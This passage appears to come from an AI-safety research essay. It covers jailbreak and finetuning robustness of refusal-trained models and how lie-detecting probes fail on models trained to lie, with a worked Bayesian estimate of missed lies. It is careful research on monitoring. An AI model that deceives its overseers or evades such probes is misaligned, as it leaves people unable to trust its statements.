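The company should still use both LoRA and full finetuning, since each succeeded on models where the other did not. It should also test conversations of several turns, where the ordering was less reliable. All 65 models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a company with a different or much larger model would need to check the ordering again. The argument also requires the model to do well after finetuning in absolute terms, not just better than other models. The TAR model trained to refuse harmful requests lost less of its protection under finetuning than the models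 it was compared with, but jailbreak prompts succeeded against it 31.4% of the time even before finetuning.

If the model meets these conditions and a new search for prompts fails, the inference is reasonable. The company's main difficulty will be finding any useful model that passes the finetuning test.

A third company trains a lie-detecting probe on a model that it prompted to lie, and the probe misses only 10% of those lies. The company wants to use it on a deployed model that may have learned to lie in training. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a particular statement by the model is a lie, and the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. If it does not flag the statement, the chance of a lie falls to

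0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 2.5%.

If the probe instead misses 60% of trained lies, the same calculation gives a risk of about 13%. A company that required a risk below 5% would wrongly pass the statement.

The evidence gives little reason to assume that the 10% will carry over. The balanced accuracy of Cooney and colleagues' best probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. Prompted models can also be less selective than trained ones. Szablewski and colleagues found that their prompted models showed their quirks on up to 12.5% of unrelated requests, while the directly trained models they reported did so on at most 1%. The company should therefore test the probe on models that learned to lie in several different ways. It should also prompt the original model to tell the same lies, to see whether a failure comes from the training or from the kind of lie.

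The company can't fully check the probe on the deployed model, because it doesn't know which of the model's statements are lies. It can estimate how often the probe raises false alarms by using routine answers it can verify, but it can't estimate how many lies the probe misses. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a detector to support confident claims about what a model believes and using it as one of several auditing tools. The company has no good basis for such claims, but it could still use the probe to choose which conversations a person should read first, provided nobody treats an unflagged conversation as honest.
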